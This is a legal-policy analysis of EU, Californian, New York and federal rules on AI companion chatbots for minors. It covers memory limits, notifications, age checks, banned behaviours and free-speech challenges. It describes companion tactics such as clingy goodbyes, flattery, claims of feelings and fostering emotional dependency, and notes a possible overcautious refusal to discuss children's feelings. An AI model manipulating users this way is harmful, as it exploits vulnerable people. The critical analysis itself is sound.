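The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, still have to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act entered into force, so companies probably won't have to follow them before 2028.

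The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission could then investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The main proposal on addictive design would let users disable addictive features such as endless scrolling and pop-ups that encourage additional purchases (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. In August 2025, the term still had no official legal definition, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025).

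Other parts of the proposal would also affect companions:

- **Manipulative interfaces.** Article 10 prohibits interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The DSA has a similar rule, but only for online platforms, and it leaves out practices that existing consumer and data protection law covers. The new rule would apply to every business with an online interface, including a companion with only private chats.
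- **In-app currency.** Companies would have to show what an item costs in real money. Where a product is aimed at minors or the company knows that they use it, the currency would be off by default for them until a parent approved it. The rule would affect all five apps in Rauh and colleagues' evaluation.
- **Loot boxes.** The proposal bans selling minors virtual boxes with unknown contents. Linky's random card draws look similar, at least where users pay for them.
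- **Vulnerable consumers.** The test would include people whose judgement is impaired by a specific misfortune or grave circumstance. Bereavement could qualify, and severe loneliness might.

An off switch works well for a daily reward or a notification, but it is harder to define for a companion's manner of speaking. The company behind the example app could provide a setting that replaces the goodbye message with "Goodbye and take care", but if the model has learned to produce clingy replies, they may take many forms, and no single setting will cover them all.

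Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises the proposal for leaving too much to users. She advises European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, and credits the Commission with serious work, including an estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer detriment a year. Her objection is particularly strong for dependent users. Someone who deletes an app and reinstalls it the same night would probably struggle to find a setting that turns a feature off and then leave it off. For satisfied adults, a setting is better than a ban because they can keep the features they like. Turning the most coercive features off by default would help dependent users with little inconvenience to satisfied adults.

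The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts* reports that Commission officials had considered going further, by turning addictive features off by default and banning particularly harmful ones aimed at children.

BEUC's report, written before the proposal, called for bans on exploitative personalisation, features designed to be addictive, and AI systems that pose as licensed professionals, such as therapists. In the public consultation, Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued that existing law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The paper acknowledges that this argument is superficially appealing, since the DSA already prohibits manipulative interfaces. That prohibition may be enough for TikTok's users, but it does not protect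 people who use AI companions that are not online platforms.

The European Parliament has pressed for legislation longer than the Commission has. In December 2023, it called for a law against addictive design and for action on dark patterns, as its *Digital Fairness Act* records.

### The KIDS Act and a minimum age

In November 2025, the European Parliament (2025) adopted a non-binding resolution calling for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree. It reasoned that minors are more vulnerable to companions because their cognitive abilities are still developing.

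A July 2026 report for the Commission took a somewhat softer line. It recommended that children under 13 not have unsupervised access to social media or AI companions, and that companies bear the burden of proving that their services are safe for minors (MLex, *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says*, 2026).

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would set age limits for social media and design rules for companions. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* reports that children under 13 could not open social media accounts at all. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* says that those under 15 could not freely create accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms. Parliament's minimum age for companions therefore seems to have no direct counterpart in the proposal.

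Article 14 instead regulates how companions and general chatbots behave towards minors. Besides the duty to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency, Roeingh describes three further rules:

- By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- Social networks, video platforms and games could not activate a built-in companion automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.
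- Providers would have to assess risks before launch and continue to monitor them afterwards. Micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring.

The exemption is unfortunate because dependency develops after launch and many companion companies are small. Another gap, according to Roeingh, is that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce the behaviour that the article restricts.

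A minimum age is easy to understand, but it depends on reliable age checks and stops protecting users when they turn 16. Article 14's design rules would leave teenagers a safer version of the product, but someone would have to decide when ordinary warmth becomes a simulated relationship. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. A chatbot that is only kind and attentive might fail that test because a lonely 13-year-old could see it as a friend.

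For the example app, the memory rule would have the most immediate effect. By default, the app could not bring up a 15-year-old's interview the next day, so it could not send the notification about whether she is nervous. It could still use her mention of suicidal thoughts the night before if it needed that information to keep her safe.

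## Designing for child users under California and New York law

California and New York restrict engagement features much more tightly for children than for adults. California relies mainly on default settings, time limits and safety procedures, while New York bans a list of things a companion might say or do. California's first companion law, SB 243, originally had a rule on engagement that also covered adults, but the legislature removed it six days before the Assembly passed the bill.

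### The engagement rule that SB 243 lost

The July 2025 version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) explains that the rule also covered emotional cues, such as an unsolicited "I miss you". The rule would have applied to Linky's random card draws and probably to the example app's goodbye message.

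The rule was still in the bill on 20 August, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), but the amendments of 4 September removed it. Those amendments also replaced independent audits with self-reporting, dropped the three-hour reminders for users not known to be minors, and exempted smart speakers and video games, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025).

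The committee analyses don't explain why the rule was dropped. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the most direct objection. It argued that the rule restricted speech and that addiction to chatbots was not clearly serious enough to justify limiting what adults could experience, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025). Trade associations objected mainly to the bill's broad definition, its audits and users' right to sue. Senator Becker, one of the bill's authors, said the narrower version "strikes the right balance", according to *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots*.

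The half of the rule about encouraging increased engagement was drafted so broadly that it could have covered almost anything, since a company encourages engagement whenever it improves its product. The legislature could have kept the half about unpredictable rewards, which was much more precise.

After the amendments, the Computer and Communications Industry Association moved from opposing the bill to supporting it, CalMatters (2025) reported. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support, partly because the new protections for children applied only if the operator knew the user was a minor.

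The protections for known minors are modest. The operator must tell the minor that the companion is an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the companion from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. These duties apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor, so a company that never asks users' ages can often say they don't apply.

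### From a vetoed bill to Adam's Law

In 2025, California's legislature also passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion that was foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that it could unintentionally lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of these products. His concern was reasonable, because almost any language model can foreseeably produce something harmful.

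Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. The two put it on hold after child safety and civil society groups objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature. SB 1119 built on the measure's framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). OpenAI negotiated over the bill, and Forlini's *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (2026) presents this as a change in the company's approach to state regulation. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

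### Establishing users' ages or protecting everyone

SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition of a companion, so it probably covers some general assistants too, as *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes. SB 1119 exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use and employers that offer one only to staff.

Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must either establish users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. In practice, it has three options:

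- **Establish ages and offer children a protected version.** Adults can still have the full product.
- **Protect everyone.** The operator doesn't need to check ages, but the restrictions on speech then apply to adults too. The protective settings stay on until the operator actually knows that the user is an adult.
- **Establish ages and exclude children.** The operator then only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

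Giving every user the protections meant for children could suit a homework helper but would not suit Replika, because those protections bar expressions of romantic interest, which many adults pay for. Character.AI chose to exclude minors before the law required anything, announcing a ban on users under 18 in October 2025.

Mobile apps will mostly establish a user's age through a signal from the user's device. Starting in 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect the user's age at account setup. The app then receives one of four age brackets (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over) and does not need a birth date or a copy of a passport.

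The signal may be missing when someone uses a companion through a web browser. The operator must then meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires it to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's proposed rules would accept facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic proof of age, but not a ticked box marked "I am over 18".

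### Settings that only a parent can change

From 1 July 2027, an operator that allows children must set the following defaults for them:

- memory of earlier conversations is off;
- push notifications are off;
- a continuous session lasts no more than one hour;
- total use of the operator's companions is no more than two hours a day.

A parent can change any of these defaults through a linked account. If no parent has linked one, the defaults stay in place, so a teenager cannot turn on notifications without a parent. Parents must also be able to block access entirely for a child under 16.

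The memory rule has exceptions. An app may keep information it needs for the child's safety or to remember preferences, including educational settings. For users aged 16 and 17, it may also store old conversations so they can continue them, provided it does not use these to build a lasting profile. Fuller memory can be on by default for this age group only if the operator has effective controls to stop it from weakening safety measures. These might, for example, prevent the companion from returning to a risky topic it discussed with the user last week.

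The notification rule became stricter as the bill progressed. An earlier version, which the technology trade association TechNet objected to, banned notifications only at night and during school hours. The final law requires notifications to be off by default at all times.

### What a companion may not say to a child in California

SB 1119 also requires "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour. Some concern immediate dangers, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversation. Those closest to engagement-driven design are:

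- discouraging the child from taking breaks, or suggesting that they need to return frequently;
- claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion;
- expressing or simulating romantic interest;
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- encouraging reliance on the companion for emotional support;
- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context";
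- asking for gifts or purchases as a way to maintain the relationship;
- encouraging the child to hide their use or get around parental controls.

The rule on praise replaced a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies, which the California Chamber of Commerce had called subjective. The new wording is easier to apply. For example, "Well done" is proportionate praise for a child who adds two fractions correctly, but calling the child a genius is not.

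The law does not expressly revive the 2025 rule on unpredictable rewards. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for such a ban, and for a ban on training models on children's conversations, but neither is in the final text. An app could therefore still offer children a random card draw, unless its own risk assessment found a danger that required a change.

A separate provision may restrict training indirectly. From July 2027, an operator may use personal information collected from a child only as necessary to provide the service, protect safety or security, or comply with the law. Training a companion on a 15-year-old's reactions to make her return more often would be hard to describe as necessary for any of these purposes.

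### Penalties and the child's right to sue

The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently left notifications on for 1,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $5 million.

A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. The claim must arise from a breach of the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or banned behaviour. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. A child who felt guilty for an evening because a chatbot pleaded with them not to leave would probably not qualify.

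These conditions are stricter than SB 243's, which let an injured person claim at least $1,000 per violation. The legislature also removed the punitive damages that an earlier version of SB 1119 allowed. The child still has to show that the violation caused the harm, which may be difficult if only the company has detailed records.

### A six-month gap in California

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors. The text does not delay the deletion, so it should take effect with the law on 1 January 2027. The new default settings, notices and limits on behaviour do not start until 1 July.

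For those six months, neither law will require break reminders for children or SB 243's specific measures against sexual content. An operator will only have to tell a child that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person would be misled. The duty to establish users' ages appears to begin in January, so companies may have to identify child users before they have any new duties towards them.

SB 243's suicide-prevention protocol will remain in force for users of every age, and other laws will still apply, including the criminal law on child sexual abuse material. The gap could be narrower if SB 300 became law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that separate bill would strengthen SB 243's rule on sexual content.

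The gap looks accidental. TechNet had complained that operators would face two overlapping sets of rules for minors. Deleting the older set solved that problem, but delaying the deletion until July would have solved it without leaving a gap. A careful company can keep its existing reminders and content controls until the new rules take effect.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's legislature unanimously passed Article 48, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and builds on the language of California's vetoed AB 1064. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which had withdrawn its support for California's SB 243, praised Article 48 as "the strongest youth AI protections in the country".

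The text from the New York State Senate prohibits operators from providing minors with a companion that does any of the following:

1. suggests that it is human, alive or experiences human emotions;
2. states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
3. presents personal opinions or makes emotional appeals;
4. engages in flattery or sycophancy;
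5. raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what they wrote;
6. uses information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters from more than twelve hours earlier or from any previous session;
7. deceives minors about its mechanical and non-sentient nature;
8. simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in some other way that the attorney general has identified in regulations;
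9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
10. encourages secrecy, self-isolation or avoidance of professional or adult help;
11. generates outputs that "optimize user engagement" in ways that override its safety guardrails;
12. produces or facilitates sexually explicit material.

The companion can't use personal information from any previous session, even one that ended ten minutes ago, so the separate twelve-hour limit on memory matters only in a session that lasts more than twelve hours.

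When she signed the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul said chatbots could no longer "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health, but the text restricts using the information, not storing it. Unlike California's memory rule, it has no express exception for safety. If a girl mentions suicidal thoughts at night and returns in the morning, using her earlier message to watch for danger may violate the law. The attorney general can issue rules under Article 48, and this should be among the first points they clarify.

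The engagement clause is weaker than its wording suggests because it applies only when engagement overrides a guardrail, and the operator largely decides what guardrails its product has. A company that never wrote a rule against pleading with users to stay could argue that its companion overrode no guardrail by doing so. The bans on emotional appeals and flattery will probably do more to change how companions behave.

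### Age checks, exemptions and penalties in New York

An operator must treat every user in New York as a minor, and withhold these features, until it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not one. An operator that doesn't want to check ages can remove the twelve features for all users, much as it can in California.

Until detailed rules are in force, the operator must check users' ages with a reasonable method that is hard to circumvent. It may rely on a user's own statement of age only if the user says they are a minor. The operator must offer more than one method, at least one of which either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterward unless another law requires keeping it.

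Article 48 exempts only companions that companies use internally and single-purpose tools that cannot respond on other topics. It has no general exemption for education.

Only the attorney general can enforce Article 48. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, but the law does not specify whether one violation means one reply, one child or one feature. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a company that trains on users' conversations, losing the model could cost far more than the fine.

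### Time limits or banned outputs

California's time limits are easy to check because a tester can open a child's account, chat for an hour and see whether the app stops. But the limits will leave a lot of use unaffected. The average Character.AI user's reported daily use is within the two-hour limit, and a child who reached the limit could open another company's app.

New York sets no time limit. Its method addresses attachment more directly and does not depend on a parent, but it is hard to apply to a language model, which can write millions of different replies. California requires reasonable measures to prevent the listed behaviour, so an occasional bad reply is not automatically a violation. New York's wording has no such qualification, so on a strict reading a single flattering sentence could break the law.

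The two states' laws also cover different tactics. In California, the "one more thing" goodbye message could count as discouraging a break. New York's law might not cover that message, which relies on curiosity and contains no flattery, opinion or obvious emotional appeal. New York bans a companion from opening a conversation with "How are you feeling today?", but California generally allows it.

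Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, describes California's law as a governance framework that also includes risk assessments and audits. She calls New York's categories sweeping and "somewhat undefined", and finds it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

Her criticism is fair, especially because companies have only about two months between the signing and the start date. New York's approach is still better suited to a child who uses a companion for 40 minutes a day and has stopped confiding in anyone else. California's limits would do more for a child who stays up until two in the morning talking to a bland chatbot.

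### Objections from companies and children's advocates

Business groups argue that both states regulate far more than companions. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo against an earlier version of the New York bill, the Business Council of New York State warned that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. It listed homework helpers, language-learning apps and coding assistants among the products affected. The final law keeps the broad definition, but two of the council's objections no longer apply because the law lets chatbots use "I" and "me" and does not allow private lawsuits.

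A homework helper can explain fractions without pretending to be a friend, so the law would not ban it, but may still rule out some useful features. The memo gives the example of a tutor that tells a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer." New York might treat this as a personal opinion. A tutor might also be unable to use what a pupil told it last week about her dyslexia, if that counts as a health or personal matter.

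In California, TechNet objected in 2025 that even a mock interview tool might "meet a user's social needs". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that a mock interview is not normally a core social relationship, but that some people do form intense attachments to general assistants. Those attachments are a good reason to cover ChatGPT, but a weaker reason to stop a 17-year-old after an hour when she is using it for an essay. Her parent can lift the limit only by linking an account.

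Age checks also require adults to give up some privacy to protect children. TechNet calls the checks intrusive and costly, and the Business Council warns that companies will collect sensitive data about everyone. California's age brackets and New York's deletion rule reduce this risk considerably, but someone using a browser may still have to scan their face or show identification to talk to a companion about something private. The device signal is less intrusive, but it is only as accurate as the age entered during setup.

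Some children's advocates wanted California to go further. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a clear ban on simulating emotional intimacy, affection or friendship with children. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted SB 1119 to adopt elements of New York's bill. The final law came closer to what they wanted by adding romantic interest, special relationships and emotional reliance to its list. It does not ban simulated friendship, so a companion can still be warm and call a child a friend if it avoids the listed behaviours.

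That compromise is sensible while the evidence on ordinary friendly conversation is unsettled. But it lets companies decide when warmth becomes encouragement to rely on the companion, and they profit from allowing more warmth.

### Other states

By July 2026, 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse. Besides California and New York, they were Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) found that most transparency provisions in state and federal legislation call for a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI, but differ on its timing and on whether it covers adults.

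Washington's restrictions are similar to California's. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Washington restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors, including romantic bonds and requests for purchases to maintain the relationship. Colorado requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. According to Eichen and Leong, its draft rules suggest that largely the same methods will satisfy both Colorado and California. Many other states protect minors only when the operator knows or has reason to know a user's age.

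### Redesigning the example app for a 15-year-old

The company behind the example app needs to exclude children, build a separate version for them, or change the product for everyone. The table shows what would happen to the app's main features for a 15-year-old.

| Feature | California, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering her sister's name and her interview | Off unless a parent turns memory on | The app cannot use these details in a later session |
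| "Your interview is tomorrow. Are you nervous?" | Off unless a parent allows both notifications and memory | Banned if the interview came up in an earlier session; the unprompted question about her feelings is also banned |
| Hoping for more time together when she says goodbye | Remove: it implies feelings and may discourage a break | Remove: it is an emotional appeal and implies a relationship |
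| A character that she names | Allowed if it doesn't claim to be human, have feelings or be in love | Risky if its name, face or backstory suggests a human being |
| Long sessions | Stop after one hour, and after two hours in a day | No limit, but Article 47's three-hour reminder still applies |

Suppose the girl writes that she is upset about failing a maths test. In either state, the app could acknowledge this and offer to go through the questions with her. The next day, the New York version could not ask whether she felt better. The California version could ask if her mother had turned memory on, as long as it didn't present itself as the one who understood her best.

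A single version could serve both states if it followed New York's rules on speech and memory and California's rules on notifications and time. It would cost less to maintain than two versions, but families in California would lose choices that their state's law allows.

One age check may not work in both states. California accepts the device's age bracket. If that bracket is based only on an age someone typed during setup, New York may treat it as self-declaration, which cannot establish that a user is an adult. The company would then need to offer New Yorkers other age-check methods before giving them the adult version.

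## Federal proposals and legal challenges to state laws

Congress has not passed a law on AI companions, so the main US rules written for them are state laws. Several federal bills would add to those rules, while other proposals would override them. None of the bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

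### The bills in Congress

| Bill | Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Treatment of children | Engagement features | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | At the start of each conversation, for users of all ages | No access to AI companions | No specific rule | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in April 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | At the start of each conversation, and on resuming one after 24 hours | Limits on memory; no advertising | Bans rewards, notifications and unprompted messages | Senate Commerce Committee approved it in August 2026 |
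| SAFE BOTS Act, committee version | At the first interaction and when asked, for users under 17 | Crisis resources if a child mentions suicide | Advice to take a break after three hours | The House passed a version in June 2026 as part of a larger bill |
| Kids Online Safety Act | None specific to chatbots | Protective default settings | Addresses features that encourage long sessions | Senate Commerce Committee approved it in August 2026; the House passed a weaker version |
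| CHAT Act | At the start and at least every 60 minutes | Parental consent and a linked parent's account | No specific rule | Introduced in September 2025 |

**The GUARD Act** is the strictest federal proposal towards children. The committee's text (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026) would require companies to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. Typing in a birth date would not be enough.

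The bill's definition of a companion could include ChatGPT. It covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". ChatGPT might meet that definition when a 15-year-old discusses a break-up with it. Civil liberties groups consider the bill's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Their concern is reasonable, because a company might respond by making its general assistant refuse to discuss a child's feelings.

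An earlier version of the GUARD Act required chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they are AI. The committee dropped that interval but kept a separate notice that the chatbot does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services, which must be repeated at "reasonably regular intervals". The US Attorney General could seek up to $250,000 per violation, while states could seek only court orders to stop violations. The bill would also create criminal offences for companies that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that engage children in sexual conduct or induce them to harm themselves.

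**The Youth AI Privacy Act** comes closest to regulating engagement-driven design directly. It applies when a company knows that a user is under 18, or when the circumstances fairly imply it. The substitute text by Senator Edward Markey, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), would bar the following for those users:

- rewards and badges based on time spent or frequency of use;
- push notifications, other than the required AI notice;
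- messages that the user did not prompt, and "any form of solicitation of engagement";
- typing bubbles and signs that the chatbot is "online".

The ban on soliciting engagement would probably cover the "one more thing" goodbye, which New York's law might not cover. The bill would also bar companies from training models on children's personal data, except to find and fix risks of harm. By default, a chatbot could use a child's personal data only within the current session, which would end after 12 hours without a message from the child, or after three days in total. A parent could extend the session to as much as 30 days.

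Senators disagreed about the memory limits. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, argued that parents should be able to allow longer memory for purposes such as language learning, while Maria Cantwell warned that unlimited memory would put children at risk (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). The committee adopted several amendments to Markey's text, and EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that these weakened some provisions and removed individuals' right to sue.

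**The SAFE BOTS Act** is part of the KIDS Act, an American package that shares its name with the EU proposal. The House passed the package by 267 to 117 on 29 June. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* describes a committee version that would stop chatbots from posing as doctors or therapists. Appalach AI's *Congress Moves on AI Chatbot Safety* gives the age limit as under 17. In the version the House passed, the duties apply if the company knew or should have known that the user was a minor, so a company would gain less from not asking users' ages.

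**The Kids Online Safety Act**, or KOSA, mainly covers social media, games, messaging and video streaming. It would matter for a companion built into one of those services, but it probably would not cover the example app. The Senate version imposes a duty of care, requiring platforms to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent specified harms to children. The House replaced this with a requirement for reasonable policies and procedures that address such harms. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the duty of care would let the government label protected speech as dangerous to minors.

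**The CHAT Act**, introduced by Senator Jon Husted, sets the shortest fixed interval of the five bills between notices. It appears to have stalled, and in July 2026 Husted and Senator Andy Kim introduced a new bill on AI companion chatbots. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that it would require parental safeguards and bar romantic interactions with children.

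The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, would enforce the Youth AI Privacy Act, the KIDS Act and the CHAT Act alongside state attorneys general.

Two other Senate bills rely heavily on parents. The CHATBOT Act, which the Commerce Committee approved with Markey's bill, would require a parent's consent before a teenager could open an account. Teen accounts without a linked parent would stay at the most protective settings, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026). Cantwell said parents could limit the time their children spend and turn off notifications and rewards. The Reason Foundation objects in *The Senate’s CHATBOT ACT could undermine privacy and free speech* that the bill would make age verification a condition of access. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) combines parental settings with safety by design and independent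 audits, much as California does.

These bills would do little for adults beyond requiring apps to tell them they are using an AI. If the GUARD Act passed, the example app would have to exclude its 15-year-old users. Under the Youth AI Privacy Act, it could keep them but would have to stop sending them the interview notification and the line about hoping for more time together, though a dependent 30-year-old would still receive both.

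### When federal law displaces state law

Pre-emption means that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. The president cannot do either by executive order alone.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 therefore works indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws the department considered too burdensome. States with such laws risk losing some federal broadband funding. The order also called on officials to draft a national framework that would override state AI laws.

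The order's child-safety exception is narrow. Under it, the proposed framework should not override otherwise lawful state protections for children. The exception governs what officials recommend to Congress and does not expressly stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

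Three proposals in 2026 would have Congress override state laws:

- **The House draft.** Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) attributes it to Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
- **The White House offer.** In June, the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for passing KOSA and federal age verification, as Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported.
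- **The Senate draft.** A September proposal would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The effect of the federal proposals on state companion laws would depend on their wording. California's time limits and New York's list of unsafe features govern how a finished product treats its users, so a federal ban on state laws about developing models might not affect them. A state rule against training models on children's reactions would be much more likely to be blocked.

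The KIDS Act instead sets a federal minimum. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that the act would displace state laws only where they conflict with it and expressly preserve those that give minors greater protection. A conflict typically exists if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. A company could advise a child to take a break after three hours, as the SAFE BOTS Act would require, and still obey California's default limit of one hour.

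*House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a coalition of 44 state attorneys general warned that the package could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. The saving clause makes that less likely, but companies could still argue in court that a particular state rule obstructs the federal law's purpose.

### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

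The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that limit speech, including speech by companies. The example app's operator could use it to challenge a state companion law. A court would first have to decide whether the law limits protected speech.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over Sewell Setzer's death, produced an early and much-discussed ruling on this question. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that its chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal district court in Florida declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, but she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech.

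The argument against protecting a companion's replies as speech is that nobody chose the words. The developers did not know what the model would write, whereas a novelist decides what a character says. The argument for protection is that people trained and instructed the model to express certain things, and that users have their own right to read the result. The point about users seems strong, because a user can learn from a chatbot's explanation of a poem even if no human wrote the explanation.

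Conway's ruling does not bind other courts. The parties settled before an appeals court could review it, so whether chatbot output is protected speech remains an open question. A cautious legislator should assume that courts will protect at least some of it.

### Is a rule on design a rule on content?

If the law does affect protected speech, the court next asks whether it depends on what the speech communicates. The answer largely determines how demanding a test the court applies:

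- **Strict scrutiny** normally applies when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to. Few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** normally applies when a law burdens speech regardless of its content. The law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.
- **Rational basis review** applies when a law does not restrict speech or another fundamental right. The government needs only a conceivable reasonable justification.

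Appeals courts have begun to apply these tests to social media laws. California's SB 976 restricts personalised "addictive feeds" for minors without a parent's consent. A technology trade association challenged the law in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to block the feed restrictions as a whole, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works. The court did block a rule that hid the number of likes on a post by default, applying strict scrutiny because the rule singled out particular information.

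In November 2025, the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce a law while an appeal continued. The law bars children under 14 from holding accounts on certain platforms with addictive features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The majority thought it was probably content-neutral and would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. Both rulings came early in their cases and neither involved a chatbot, but they suggest that state laws are more likely to survive a challenge if they regulate how a product delivers material rather than the material itself.

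The distinction between design and content is harder to draw for a companion. A social network can switch off autoplay without changing its videos, but a companion holds attention partly through what it writes. A judge would therefore see a rule against emotional appeals as a rule about words, even though an engineer would consider it a design rule.

### How the state rules might fare

No court appears to have ruled on the main provisions of California's or New York's companion laws by early December 2026. Courts would probably apply different legal tests to different provisions.

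AI notices are the safest from legal challenge. The Congressional Research Service says courts may apply a lenient test to laws that make a company disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its product. A notice that the user is talking to an AI fits that description well. The GUARD Act's notice that a chatbot provides no psychological services is easier to dispute, especially for an app designed to support mental health.

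**Notification defaults** also have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. California's rule applies regardless of what a notification says, and children can still open the app whenever they choose.

**Time limits** are less certain. California's one-hour session limit applies regardless of content, so a court might apply intermediate scrutiny. A company could argue that the limit also cuts off homework and so burdens more speech than necessary. In early 2026, a federal judge blocked a Virginia law that limited children under 16 to one hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent agreed otherwise. California's law also lets parents change the limit, which makes it less restrictive, but the Supreme Court has been sceptical of laws that require a parent's permission before a child can receive speech.

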